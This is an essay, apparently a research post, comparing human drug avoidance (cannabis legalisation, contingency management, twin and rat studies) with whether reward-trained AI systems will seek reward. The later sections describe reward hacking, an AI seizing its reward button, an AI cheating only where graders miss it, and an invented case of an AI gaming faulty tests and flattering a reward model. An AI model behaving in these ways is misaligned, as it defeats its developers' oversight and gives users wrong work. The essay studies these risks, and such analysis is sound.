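A cost can be absent from someone's life because it was removed or because it was never there. A woman who avoids drugs may live under a drug ban until it is repealed when she is 40, or she may grow up in a country that never had one. The repeal can test whether her avoidance still depends on the ban, but not whether she developed it because of the ban, since she had already grown up under it.

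The cost explanation predicts more drug use both after a ban is repealed and among people who grow up without one. The value explanation predicts that a repeal will change little, but it makes no prediction about people who grow up without the ban unless it includes an account of where the values came from.

| Why people avoid the drug | If the costs disappear now | If the costs had never existed |
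|---|---|---|
| They fear the costs | More people use it | More people use it |
| They have values learned from the costs | Little changes at first | More people use it |
| They have values with other origins | Little changes | Little changes |

Most of the human evidence concerns costs that disappeared when people were already adults. This evidence can show whether they feared a particular cost, but not whether they learned any remaining aversion from that cost.

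### Cannabis in Germany before and after legalisation

Germany banned the possession and sale of cannabis in 1929 and partly lifted the ban on 1 April 2024. Adults can now possess the drug, grow it at home or join a non-profit growing club. In *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization*, Michael Specka and his colleagues surveyed patients at a psychiatric hospital in Essen, 143 in 2022 and 117 in late 2024 and early 2025. More than four fifths had depression or another mood disorder, and the researchers excluded people with psychosis or an addiction to anything except nicotine. About a quarter had used cannabis in the past year.

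The patients rated 22 statements about cannabis from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("completely true"). Average agreement with a statement about fearing a police investigation fell from 4.5 to 3.6 after legalisation. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, such as age and smoking, no other attitude had changed measurably. Worry about mental illness averaged 4.3 before and 4.6 after, and reluctance to deal with drug scenes averaged 5.9 and 5.7. The samples were small, so the study could have missed real shifts of about half a point. Patients also wrote down their main reason for not using cannabis. In 2022, 11.2% named its illegality or the legal consequences, compared with 1.7% (two people) after legalisation.

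The researchers then described licensed cannabis shops, which the government had proposed but not introduced, and asked patients whether they would buy cannabis there. The share who said no was 58.7% in 2022 and 71.8% after legalisation.

Buying from a licensed shop would have been legal in either survey, so the patients in 2022 were already imagining a world without the penalty. The rise in refusals therefore doesn't show that the law had never been stopping them. It is better evidence against Miech's suggestion, made about American teenagers, that people take legalisation as a sign that cannabis is safe. If the Essen patients had taken it that way, refusals should have fallen.

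Specka and his colleagues don't know why refusals rose. The public debate about legalisation had drawn attention to the drug's harms. Patients may also have understood the question differently, because in 2022 the shops would have been the only legal source, but by late 2024 there were others. However, only one patient definitely planned to grow cannabis and three to join a club. Refusals rose both among patients who had used cannabis in the past year (from 30.2% to 44.8%) and among those who had not (from 68.9% to 80.0%), so a change in the proportion of users can't explain much of the rise.

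The two surveys also questioned different people. In 2022, 29 of the 187 patients the researchers screened declined to take part. In the later survey, 68 of 222 declined, partly because another study was recruiting on the same wards. If the patients who declined were more relaxed about cannabis, the later sample would be more opposed to it than the hospital's patients overall.

The legal risk was also small to begin with. The police still filed complaints about small amounts of cannabis, but the region's authorities had not pursued them for more than twenty years. A patient who knew this had little to fear in 2022, so legalisation is unlikely to have reassured her much.

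More importantly, the health risks remained. Cannabis can make depression worse, so a patient who avoided it for that reason in 2022 had just as much reason to avoid it in 2025. Worries about mental health and addiction were the most common main reasons for avoiding it in both surveys. The study therefore suggests that fear of the law was keeping few of these patients off cannabis, but its results are consistent with the view that fear of illness was.

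People can have a reason to avoid a drug and still avoid it when that reason no longer applies. In 2022 the patients agreed strongly (an average of 5.6) with the statement that they did not take drugs that were prohibited in Germany. Two years later cannabis was no longer prohibited, but patients were no keener to use it. Most of them presumably had another reason that was enough by itself.

The comparison between users and abstainers fits poorly with the idea that people learn their aversion by seeing the damage. Patients who had used cannabis in the past year were more likely than abstainers to say they had watched someone become sluggish from it. They probably knew more cannabis users and so had more chances to see this, but seeing it had not put them off cannabis.

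In Germany as a whole, the first year also brought little change. *Cannabis Consumption Before and After Partial Legalization in Germany* (Hoch, Krowartz and colleagues, 2025) found that 9.8% of adults under 65 had used cannabis in the past year in 2024, compared with 8.8% in 2021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Use had nearly doubled between 2012 and 2021, while the ban was still in force. *One year after partial legalisation in Germany* (Orth, Eckhardt and Nitzsche, 2026) found a significant increase between 2023 and 2025 only among men aged 18 to 25, whose use had been rising since 2008. People may lie in surveys, but *Cannabis Use Largely Stable Following Partial Legalization* (Bindler and Stoica, 2026) found no systematic short-term change in wastewater either.

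Hoch and colleagues warn that it is too soon to see a clear effect. Home growers needed time to raise a crop, and few clubs had permission to open in 2024. But the slow start is useful for studying why people abstain. Germany removed a penalty without immediately making cannabis widely available in shops, so its early figures are better evidence of the effect of the penalty alone.

### Legal cannabis in North America

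Studies from North America cover a longer period, and some did find an effect. Zellers, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of recreational cannabis legalization on cannabis use*, studied American twins aged 24 to 47. In 111 pairs of identical twins, one twin lived in a state where recreational cannabis was legal and the other in a state where it was not. The twins in legal states used cannabis more often, even after the researchers accounted for how often each twin had used it before 2014. The researchers estimated that legalisation increased frequency of use by about 20%.

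This is an unusually good test of present dependence because the twins in a pair have the same genes and mostly had the same childhood, including the same parents and family disasters. Both had the chance to learn any aversion taught at home, so the difference between them probably has more to do with where they live now. But the twins chose where to live, and one who was becoming more interested in cannabis might have moved to a legal state partly for that reason.

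Average frequency could also rise because existing users use cannabis more often, even if no abstainers start. *Recreational cannabis legalization has had limited effects* reports a similar difference in 240 pairs of twins, probably including many of the same people, but no increase in cannabis use disorder.

Some studies do look at people who had been abstaining. *The Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Cannabis Use and Associated Outcomes* (Farrelly, Wardell and colleagues, 2023) reviews 28 articles on changes in substance use. One, which followed 21,863 Americans, found that non-users were more likely to start using cannabis in states that had legalised it for recreational use. Another found the same among teenagers who vaped but had never used cannabis.

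The law may deter some people who seem to abstain because of their values. Joseph Palamar surveyed almost 10,000 American high-school seniors, and the Partnership to End Addiction quotes him as struck by how many very religious students, and students whose friends disapproved of marijuana, intended to try it if it became legal. Intentions are a poor guide to what teenagers do, but a researcher who infers people's reasons from their religion could easily be wrong about some of them.

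*Cannabis Use and Misuse Following Recreational Cannabis Legalization* (McDonald, Doggett and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,428 adults in Canada from the month before legalisation in October 2018 until five years after it. At the start, 749 of them had not used cannabis in the previous six months. In this group, the share of days on which they used cannabis rose by about 0.8 percentage points a year, which comes to about 4% of days, or 15 days a year, after five years.

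Very different patterns of use could produce this average. It would be 15 days a year if everyone in the group smoked a joint slightly more than once a month, or if a tenth of them used cannabis on 150 days and the rest never touched it. Some of the 749 were probably former users who would have started again anyway. There was also no comparison group in a place that kept its ban, so the rise may have had little to do with the law.

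These studies suggest that the law deters some people, but that most abstainers keep abstaining for at least a few years after it changes. However, nearly all the adults studied grew up under prohibition, so their continued abstinence could reflect either an aversion learned under it or a value with some other origin.

### When the payments stop

A change in the law affects everyone at once, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. Addiction clinics can test the effect of a cost better because they can randomly choose which patients face it and later remove it. In a treatment called contingency management, patients earn vouchers or prizes when a urine test shows that they have not used drugs, so using drugs means losing the reward. When the programme ends, that cost disappears but their other reasons for abstaining remain.

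If patients abstained only for the vouchers, they should do no better than other patients once the vouchers stop. If abstaining for vouchers led some of them to care about being sober, part of the benefit should last.

While the payments continue, they work well. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* pooled trials in which patients earned rewards for staying off stimulants such as cocaine. On average, these patients did better than the comparison groups by 0.70 standard deviations.

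*Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 randomised trials that tested patients' urine up to a year after the payments ended. The median follow-up was 24 weeks after treatment, according to the Center for Health Care Strategies. The odds of being abstinent were 1.22 times as high for patients who had received payments as for patients who had received other treatments (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.44).

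Suppose that 30% of the comparison patients were abstinent at follow-up, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.22 would raise the odds to 0.52, or about 34% of patients, with a confidence interval from just over 30% to about 38%. By a standard conversion, the effect of 0.70 during treatment corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.6, which would raise 30% to about 60%. This comparison is rough because the two reviews covered different patients and different comparison treatments, but most of the effect seems to fade once the payments stop.

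The small remainder may have arisen because some patients came to value sobriety. Others may have lost some of their craving during months without the drug, or found a job they didn't want to lose. Ginley and colleagues found that longer programmes had more lasting effects, which would make sense if internalization takes time. But they tested 18 possible influences, and about one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance.

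These patients also differ from the woman at the party because they were already dependent on a drug and had to resist it, whereas she has never wanted heroin. The trials show that a cost can keep people away from a drug without producing much lasting aversion, but they don't show how much aversion a child acquires from years of hearing about overdoses.

### Growing up without the costs

Nobody has raised children in a world where heroin is harmless, so we have no direct evidence of whether they would still avoid it. The cycles in which a generation forgets a drug's victims and starts using it again are some evidence of historical dependence, but prices and supply changed over the same decades. Germany, which ended its old cannabis ban in 2024, may eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could compare children who were five that year, once they turn 25, with people who were already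 25 when the ban ended. The two groups would still differ in much besides the law.

Twin studies can address a narrower question, whether people learn their disapproval of drugs at home. Karinen and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, Drugs, and Genes*, asked 8,118 Finnish twins and siblings for their moral views on recreational drug use. They estimated that genes accounted for 53% of the variation in how strongly people condemned it. The rest came from the unique environment, meaning experiences that siblings don't share, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the same title. Growing up in the same household or community had no detectable effect.

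The estimate relies on the fact that identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If A is the share of variation due to genes and C is the share due to the environment that twins have in common, the simplest model gives

similarity of identical twins = A + C

similarity of fraternal twins = A/2 + C

where similarity means the correlation between the two twins' scores. With A at 0.53 and C at zero, the correlations are 0.53 for identical twins and about 0.27 for fraternal twins. If the family home accounted for another fifth of the variation, C would be 0.2 and both correlations would be higher by that amount, at 0.73 and 0.47. Fraternal twins would then resemble each other far more than their genes could explain.

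The Finnish results count against the idea that people get their disapproval of drugs mainly from their parents. If parents' warnings made children more disapproving, twins whose parents warned them about drugs every week should both condemn drugs more strongly than twins whose parents never mentioned them. The results show no sign of this. At least for drugs, they are also hard to reconcile with Rozin's view that parents are good at passing on moralized attitudes.

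Twin studies can, however, miss the effect of costs that a whole society sees. Suppose that every child in Finland sees the same frightening film about heroin, and that it adds two points to each child's score for condemning drugs. Because every score rises by the same amount, the correlations between twins don't change. The film would not show up in A or C, even if Finns would hardly condemn drugs at all without it.

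The genetic share can also include effects of learning. An anxious child may remember the film for years, while a bolder child soon forgets it. If genes help to make children anxious, identical twins will tend to react to the film in the same way, and their similar views will add to the genetic share. Yet neither twin would have the aversion if nobody had shown them the film. So condemnation of drugs could be highly heritable even if everyone learned it from the costs.

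The model can also miss the effects of events within a family. If the woman at the party had a twin sister, their uncle's overdose would count as shared environment only to the extent that it made them more alike. If she found him while her sister was away, it might have affected only her. Overdoses are also rare, so they could greatly affect the families involved and still explain very little of the variation in a country.

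Karinen and colleagues mainly examined another possible source of condemnation, people's attitudes toward casual sex. People who are less open to it tend to condemn drugs more, and genes accounted for about 75% of this link. The researchers argue that people who want committed relationships benefit when those around them want the same, and that they oppose drugs because they associate drugs with casual sex. If so, some people's opposition to drugs doesn't come from concern about prison or overdoses, though it would still depend on what they believe drugs lead to.

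Condemning drugs is also different from avoiding them. In an American study of nearly 1,200 pairs of male twins, the home that twins had shared strongly influenced whether they used illicit drugs (VCU News, 2003). A home could do this without changing anyone's values, for example if the parents watched their sons closely or if dealers worked on the same street. The American and Finnish studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that upbringing may affect people's drug use more than their opinion of drugs.

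### Rats with something better to do

Rats have no drug laws and are not taught about addiction. In Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, rats could press one lever for an injection of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day they tried each lever twice, then made eight choices in which they could have only one of the two rewards. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water.

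The rats did learn to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing, and they preferred cocaine to plain water. But they still preferred saccharin, even at cocaine doses up to half the amount that causes convulsions. In another test, 11 rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. Their daily intake more than tripled in that time, but none came to prefer cocaine to sweet water.

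In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats access to another rat instead of sugar. They report that this prevented the rats from taking drugs, whatever the dose and even when the rats scored high on a measure of addiction. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, notes that the drugs included heroin. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) extends the result to relapse in rats that had spent ten days learning to take cocaine or heroin.

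These experiments undermine the assumption, easily made by both sides of the human dispute, that a drug's reward is so strong that something must be holding back people who avoid it. Rats turned down cocaine without fearing arrest or foreseeing addiction. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a review, points out that most experiments on drug-taking let animals choose only between the drug and nothing. Cocaine use by an animal with no alternative is weak evidence of how someone with friends, children and a job she likes would behave. Even if heroin carried no penalties, many people might not take it because they would rather do other things.

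The rat experiments support the value explanation less than this might suggest. Saccharin is also an intense reward that rats never met in the wild, so they chose one shortcut to pleasure over another. Their choice is closer to what Turner's commenters said about delicious food than to a person refusing heroin for the sake of her children. The rats also faced a cost, because each choice of cocaine meant giving up sweet water. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers raised the number of lever presses needed for sweet water, up to 16 times the number for cocaine, until the rats' preference reversed. Company also protected Venniro's rats less when they had to wait for it or were punished for choosing it.

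The rats also didn't abstain. In Lenoir's experiment they chose cocaine about 16% of the time and, counting the compulsory samples, took about three doses a day. A person who turned down cocaine five times out of six would still be a regular user. The experiments may help to explain why most people who try a drug don't organise their lives around it, but the original question was why most people never try heroin.

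Rats aren't entirely free of social influence either. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of how companions affect drug use, describes an experiment in which rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, an article on paying patients to abstain, discusses applying Venniro's findings to people and notes that people differ more than rats do in what they would choose instead of drugs. Company might keep one person off drugs but not someone whose friends offer them.

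### The study nobody can run

To separate the explanations properly, researchers would have to control both the costs people grow up with and the costs they face as adults. Suppose they could randomly assign each town in a country either ordinary heroin, with its ban, stigma and overdoses, or a harmless version that is legal, cheap and respectable. They would have to assign whole towns, because a child can't grow up without stigma if her classmates despise drug users. When the children turned 25, the researchers would offer ordinary heroin to half of those from each kind of town and the harmless version to the other half. The table gives invented percentages for how many in each group would accept.

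| | Offered ordinary heroin | Offered harmless heroin |
|---|---|---|
| **Grew up with the costs** | 1% | 4% |
| **Grew up without the costs** | 10% | 40% |

Among people who grew up with the costs, removing them now raises acceptance by only 3 points, so their avoidance depends little on present costs. But 40% of people who grew up without the costs accept harmless heroin, compared with 4% of those who grew up with them. That difference would be strong evidence that most of the aversion was learned. If only 4% of each group accepted it, their values would seem to have some other origin. If 40% of each group accepted it, fear of present costs would explain most of the avoidance, and childhood would hardly matter.

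Harmless heroin doesn't exist. If researchers used real heroin and hid its dangers from the children, some of the children would become addicted and die. Even with a safe drug, the children could not consent to their upbringing. Their parents would remember ordinary heroin and might pass on their horror of it, so the researchers would probably have to wait for a second generation. They would also have to keep the towns apart all that time, which phones and the internet would make impossible.

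The result might be ambiguous even if all this worked. In a town with harmless heroin, many adults would probably use it, and children would see them enjoying themselves. If those children later accepted the drug, it might be because they had never learned to dislike it, or because their neighbours had taught them to like it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would also need towns where heroin was harmless but nobody used it.

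A safer experiment could use a harmless pleasure, such as an unfamiliar sweet. Researchers would tell some children that it was dangerous and disgusting, reveal years later that this was false, and then see who still refused it. This would require frightening children on purpose, and the results would apply only to sweets.

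## What does human restraint tell us about trained AI systems?

Nobody can run the experiment that would separate values from costs in humans, but people who write about AI still use human restraint as evidence. Some find it reassuring, and others take it as a warning.

The hopeful inference goes like this:

1. Reward shapes people as they learn during their lives.
2. Drugs offer a shortcut to reward, and people know about it.
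3. Most people refuse the shortcut because of what they care about.
4. Trained AI systems will resemble people in this respect.
5. So an AI system that reward has shaped need not seek reward.

The sceptical inference accepts the first two premises and then goes a different way:

3. Most people refuse the shortcut because of penalties such as arrest and illness.
4. Without the penalties, they would take it.
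5. An AI system would face no such penalties.
6. So it would seek reward.

Learned aversion weakens the fourth premise of the hopeful inference. Most people may refuse heroin because it repels them, but it may repel them because they heard about overdoses as children. If so, an AI system would need some equivalent of that experience before anyone could expect it to resemble them.

The problem is smaller for the values that Hibbard and Turner had in mind. Hibbard learned from methamphetamine's harms only that the drug threatens his marriage; his love for his wife came from elsewhere. In their version of the argument, an AI could get its values from ordinary training, but it would still have to learn that seeking reward would put those values at risk.

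The weak step in the sceptical inference is from the third premise to the fourth. Someone can come to dislike heroin because of the penalties, yet go on refusing it if they are removed. An AI penalised during training might likewise keep avoiding the shortcut afterwards. The fifth premise is also doubtful, because developers who catch an AI cheating can penalise it, retrain it or switch it off.

The two sides disagree about whether training produces agents that choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward. People are useful evidence on this question because they are learners we can observe. A sceptic could instead rely on Ring and Orseau's result that reinforcement-learning agents will choose the delusion box, but that result is about agents defined to choose this way, so it doesn't show that training produces them.

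Even Turner thinks this evidence supports both sides. In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he says the strongest argument he knows for expecting AI to seek reward is that human brains learn by reinforcement and people often care, to some degree, about something closely tied to reward.

### How little abstention tells us

The fact that most people abstain can't favour one explanation much if both predicted it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

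new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if values are the reason) / (probability of the observation if costs are the reason)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that most people abstain from heroin is 0.9 if the value explanation is true and 0.85 if the cost explanation is true. Observing that most people abstain then favours the value explanation by a factor of 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give the value explanation a probability of 51.4%. Adding more countries where most people abstain would add little evidence, since those countries have similar laws and similar overdose risks.

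We would learn more from an observation that the explanations predict differently, such as what people would do if heroin were harmless. The next table, also invented, splits the value explanation in two by the source of the values.

| | Probability that most people abstain | Probability that most of them would also refuse harmless heroin |
|---|---|---|
| **Values not learned from costs** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
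| **Values learned from costs** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Fear of present costs** | 0.85 | 0.2 |

Suppose we start with the three explanations equally likely and then somehow learn that most people abstain and would also refuse harmless heroin. The probability that fear of present costs is the explanation falls from 33% to about 11%. The other two explanations rise to about 45% each, and no number of further refusals by the same people would show which of them is right.

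The difficulty of separating values from external costs makes it harder to predict what an AI will do. If people's values formed independently of those costs, an AI might acquire similar values without ever facing a penalty, but it might not if people learned their values from the costs.

### Before the first dose

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI systems that learn somewhat like brains, has given the most detailed account of how a reward-trained learner could turn down reward. He sets it out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, reinforcement-learning researchers who expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience.

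In the systems Byrnes has in mind, the reward function scores what has happened, and a separate value function, which the system learns, estimates how good a plan would be. When the system considers a plan, it consults the value function. The reward function affects the value function only after the system has acted. Leaving out later rewards, the update is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

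where α sets how fast the system learns. Suppose that a man's value function gives using heroin −20, that the drug would deliver a reward of 100, and that α is 0.5. (These numbers are invented too.) He turns heroin down because −20 is worse than staying at home. Since he never uses it, no reward arrives and the value stays at −20. If he did use it once, the value would jump to −20 + 0.5 × 120, or 40, and he would want it again.

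Byrnes agrees that wireheading is an attractor, a state that a learner tends to stay in once it gets there. But whether a person takes the first dose depends on the values they already have. Byrnes doubts that anyone could get hooked just by understanding very well how a drug works.

This explains how a learner can refuse a reward, but it fits both explanations of why people refuse drugs. The man's value function would give the same −20 whether the score came from picturing a prison cell, picturing his neglected children, or disgust he acquired at school. If the law changed, only the part of the score that came from picturing the prison cell would necessarily disappear.

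On this account, much also depends on whether the learner has had a first dose. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers connecting an AI's reward to a physical button and promising to press it in return for work. He thinks this is a terrible plan, because a capable enough AI would try to seize the button. He compares the button to an addictive drug and says telling the AI about it would not be enough. Someone would have to press it while the AI watched. A few presses should be plenty, much as someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to get back there.

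The woman at the party has never tried heroin. An AI in training may differ, because it attempts its tasks a huge number of times and some of the tests that score it have flaws. If it gets a high score by accidentally exploiting a flaw, it has had something like a first dose, and its earlier values no longer protect it in the way Byrnes describes. This depends on how often the flaws turn up and whether the AI learns to see them as a general route to reward.

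Byrnes uses drug avoidance as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a learner ends up pursuing something other than what its reward function scores, and he doesn't regard it as a success from the designer's point of view. Some people go further and change their own reward system, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. We may admire that in a person, but a programmer relying on the reward function to control an AI would be alarmed if the AI did the same.

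### What evolution may have supplied

A critic who discussed the post with Byrnes thought his account made the result depend on a delicate balance. For example, an agent might get a reward whenever someone presses a button. If it is very stupid, it may be satisfied with videos of the button. A cleverer agent will care about the real button, and a slightly cleverer one will notice the wire behind it and go for that instead. The critic saw no reason why an agent should stop learning once it cared about the button.

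Byrnes replied that the videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward follows them. He compared this to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she used to love, feels nothing and turns it off. The wire is different because the agent has never tried it. If the agent thinks pressing the real button is the best thing in the world, cutting into the wall would destroy that thing and make the agent stop caring about it. He added that he likes to think he is fairly smart, and he doesn't want to take addictive drugs.

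The critic accepted the fact about drugs but drew the opposite lesson from it. If reinforcement within a lifetime leads to wireheading, and people don't wirehead, something else must be protecting them, and the critic proposed evolution. In an environment where any mistake is fatal, an individual can't learn from its mistakes, but a species can still evolve to avoid them, because those who make them leave no descendants. On this view, people care about the real world because they inherited the tendency to, and an AI that learned only from its own rewards would lack it.

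Evolution can't have specifically prepared anyone for heroin, which chemists first made in the nineteenth century. But it might have given people more general protection, such as disgust, attachment to their families, or a readiness to learn from other people's disasters. Byrnes accepts that evolution matters but thinks it works partly through learning. For example, people inherit a fear of heights, which helps them learn to be careful around cliffs.

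Most people who are afraid of heights have never had a bad fall. Their fear derives from the costs of falls that people suffered long ago. So even if we found that someone's dislike of drugs came from neither her own experience nor her upbringing, costs could still explain it.

If the critic is right, showing an AI the harm that reward-seeking does would not be enough to teach it human-like restraint. People who developed a lasting horror of heroin after seeing an overdose may have needed an inherited disposition as well. The Finnish twin study fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because it measured differences between people, not what they all inherit.

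### A different kind of learner

In a separate exchange, about Turner's 2024 essay, another critic doubted that the drug analogy was strong evidence of anything. It would be informative if the human brain were a simple reinforcement learner trained on pleasure and pain, but the critic saw no reason to assume that. People may be "metacognitive" agents, which reason about their own learning. Such an agent can recognise, before taking a drug, that the decision would be hard to undo.

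Leventov makes a similar objection to the example of crossing the world for cocaine. He argues that people are not reinforcement-learning agents, either in how their neurons work or in how they think, so examples about people are misleading in a discussion of such agents.

This objection affects both inferences, since both assume that reward shapes people. In response to the metacognition argument, Byrnes said that human restraint would still be some evidence about a future AI with the same kind of metacognition. The critic agreed that such an agent could avoid wireheading, but didn't regard it as a reinforcement learner in the usual sense. If so, the human evidence is more useful the more an AI learns like us, and we would have to know something about how the AI learns before using that evidence.

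The two also disagreed about how valuable it would be for an AI to avoid wireheading. Byrnes described a case where two faults might cancel out. The reward function is flawed, for example by giving the highest reward to an AI that hacks its own memory, but the AI doesn't end up wanting whatever the reward function scores. It foresees that the hack would change its goals, so it never tries it and never gets hooked. Byrnes called this a "miraculous cancellation" and said nobody should assume it will happen, but he thought specific arguments for it were worth considering.

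The critic answered that this would not cancel anything out, because the AI would probably fail in another way that was just as bad. A rocket with a faulty navigation system may well miss the Moon, but that doesn't make it likely to land on Mars. Learning that an AI won't seek reward rules out one bad goal among a great many, but it doesn't show that the AI has a good one.

The critic's point is compatible with Byrnes's narrower claim that one particular failure might not occur, but it does limit how much hope the inference justifies. A con man might refuse heroin because he needs a clear head to cheat pensioners. The value explanation fits him perfectly, and he would still refuse if heroin were legal and safe, but nobody would want an AI with his values.

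### When penalties teach only caution

If people learn lasting values from external costs, developers might be able to produce a similar effect in an AI on purpose. They could penalise it whenever it games a test, and hope it comes to avoid gaming tests even when nobody is checking.

Studies of people show that outside influence sometimes has a lasting effect, but they don't show when to expect one. In Kelman's study, the expert had a lasting effect on students, but the man who controlled funding did not. When addiction patients were paid to abstain, most of the benefit faded after the payments stopped. An AI penalized for cheating could learn to dislike cheating, or it could learn to cheat only where the grader won't catch it. If the grader caught every attempt in training, an AI of either kind would earn the same score, so the penalties would give us no reason to expect one kind rather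 than the other.

Byrnes expects caution to be the usual result in agents that learn mostly from experience. He rejects the idea that an agent with reason to cooperate in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about other people and only made them better at faking it.

He attributes this to innate social drives, which make most people want to fit in for its own sake. If you see a man you admire queuing for ice cream, you learn where to get ice cream, but you may also feel a slight wish to join him. Someone without social drives would learn only about the ice cream. The boy who spent years laughing at crack users with his friends came to share their contempt. A learner with no wish to be like his friends could hear the same jokes and learn only that people laugh at crack users, which is a reason to hide any crack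 use.

Byrnes says nobody knows how to write these drives into a reward function, although he is working on it. His prediction that agents without them will only pretend to be kind rests on theory and the comparison with sociopaths. But if he is even roughly right, penalties that give a child a lasting aversion could have a very different effect on a machine.

Timing could matter as well. Parents usually warn children about heroin before anyone offers it to them. A training penalty for cheating is more like fining a drug user, because it comes after the AI has cheated, and perhaps after it has got away with cheating several times.

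An AI could also end up somewhere between a lasting aversion and mere caution. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an AI that follows its developers' written rules when they clearly forbid something, even if this lowers its score, but otherwise does whatever scores well. A person like this might never touch heroin but still persuade a doctor to prescribe more painkillers than he needs, because his aversion, though sincere, covers only what he recognises as drug use.

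### Learning from what people write

Language models could also acquire an aversion to drugs from the huge amount of human text they learn to predict before any training with rewards. That text includes memoirs of addiction, news reports of overdoses and anti-drug leaflets. A model could pick up people's attitude to drugs from it without ever being penalized, somewhat as children learn to find smoking disgusting without knowing the evidence about lung cancer.

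This may work more directly in a language model than in a child. A child who watches someone refuse a cigarette has to want to imitate her before it changes what he does. As Byrnes explains, a model that learns to predict what people write next also learns to write it. In 2025 he thought a chatbot's apparent kindness was some evidence of real kindness, because the model had mostly inherited its behaviour from people in this way. He expected apparent kindness to become less reassuring as reinforcement learning accounted for more of what AI systems can do.

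A model that inherits a human attitude to heroin may not have the same attitude to reward. It could write a moving refusal of heroin and still exploit a faulty test, because the memoirs it learned from don't liken faulty tests to drugs. It would have to make that connection itself or learn it from people who have written about it.

Kokotajlo also cites a preliminary experiment that found the opposite effect: models became more inclined to engage in reward hacking after reading documents claiming that AI systems do it. People who read about addiction may likewise become curious about drugs. Kokotajlo leaves open whether later training with rewards would remove such effects.

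Even if the human aversion to drugs came entirely from external costs, a language model might acquire a similar aversion without facing those costs. But its aversion would be a copy of one that people formed to protect their own bodies, families and freedom, and it is hard to say how much of it would apply to a test score.

### Addicts in a forecast of AI goals

Kokotajlo's forecast instead draws the comparison with people who do take the shortcut. The forecast, written to accompany a scenario about the near future, considers what goals an imagined AI called Agent-3 would have. One hypothesis is that Agent-3 would try to get reinforced, or to score highly on whatever its developers measured. The main argument is that an AI with any other goal would sometimes score lower than one obsessed with its score, and training would correct it each time.

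One of the forecast's arguments against reinforcement becoming a prominent goal for Agent-3 is that few people are obsessed with their own reinforcement. The closest examples it gives are drug addicts and egoists who put their own happiness above everything else. Kokotajlo put the probability of this outcome at 50%, and two colleagues put it at 5% and 20%. The human comparison was one of several considerations, so these figures don't show how much weight anyone gave it.

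The rarity of addicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone has to try a drug before becoming addicted to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of people try heroin and a quarter of them become addicted. Then one person in 400 is an addict, which makes reward-seeking look like a rare accident. But if everybody tried heroin and the same proportion became addicted, one person in four would be an addict. If costs keep most people from trying heroin, the figure of one in 400 mainly reflects those costs. For an AI that is likely to come across the shortcut during training, one in four would be the more relevant figure.

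The forecast also makes a broader comparison, in which reward-seeking looks much more common. An appendix describes an employee who pursues fairly short-term things that probably engage the brain's reward circuitry, such as promotions, a manager's approval and good times with friends. Many people are at least partly like this. The penalties for wanting a promotion are small, so these people fit the pattern that Turner's commenters saw in delicious food.

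Whether such an employee is seeking reward depends on a distinction the forecast makes about AI. An AI might want the reinforcement itself, in which case it would edit the code that scores it if it could. Or it might want to do whatever would have scored well, and leave the code alone. Taking heroin is more like editing the code, and working for a promotion is more like scoring well. Most people's refusal of heroin is at best evidence about the first kind of AI. We can learn very little from it about an AI that leaves its scoring code alone but will do almost anything for a good score.

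## Can values and penalties be told apart in AI systems?

Developers can retrain a copy of an AI model with one thing changed, whereas nobody can raise the woman at the party again without her uncle's overdose to see whether she would still refuse heroin. Developers can also save copies of the model at different stages of training and put the same copy in the same situation hundreds of times. But a model may detect that it is being tested, and then its good behaviour can be as hard to interpret as a student's answers to a questionnaire about marijuana.

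### Different motives, same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains how several motives can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. It describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect what the AI does. A litter-collecting robot, for example, might have a pattern that makes it reach for any litter it sees. The patterns that most influence the finished AI tend to be those whose actions led training to strengthen them. The paper defines a motive as a pattern that favours whichever actions are predicted to bring about a particular result.

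Their main example is an agent that writes computer code. Simplified a little, the causes and effects run like this:

1. The agent writes a program.
2. The program passes or fails some tests, a few of which contain mistakes, and a separate AI called a reward model rates it.
3. The tests passed and the rating add up to the reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to a high reward.
5. Patterns that are strong at the end of training influence what the AI does in deployment, when people put it to work.
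6. That influence has further effects on the world, which could include more of something the AI wants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can earn one point on each of ten tests and up to five more from a reward model's rating. Two of the tests are faulty and pass only programs that give a wrong answer. An AI that wants to write what the user asked for passes the other eight and gets a rating of four, for a total of 12. An AI that also satisfies the faulty tests and flatters the reward model passes all ten and gets a rating of five, for a total of 15.

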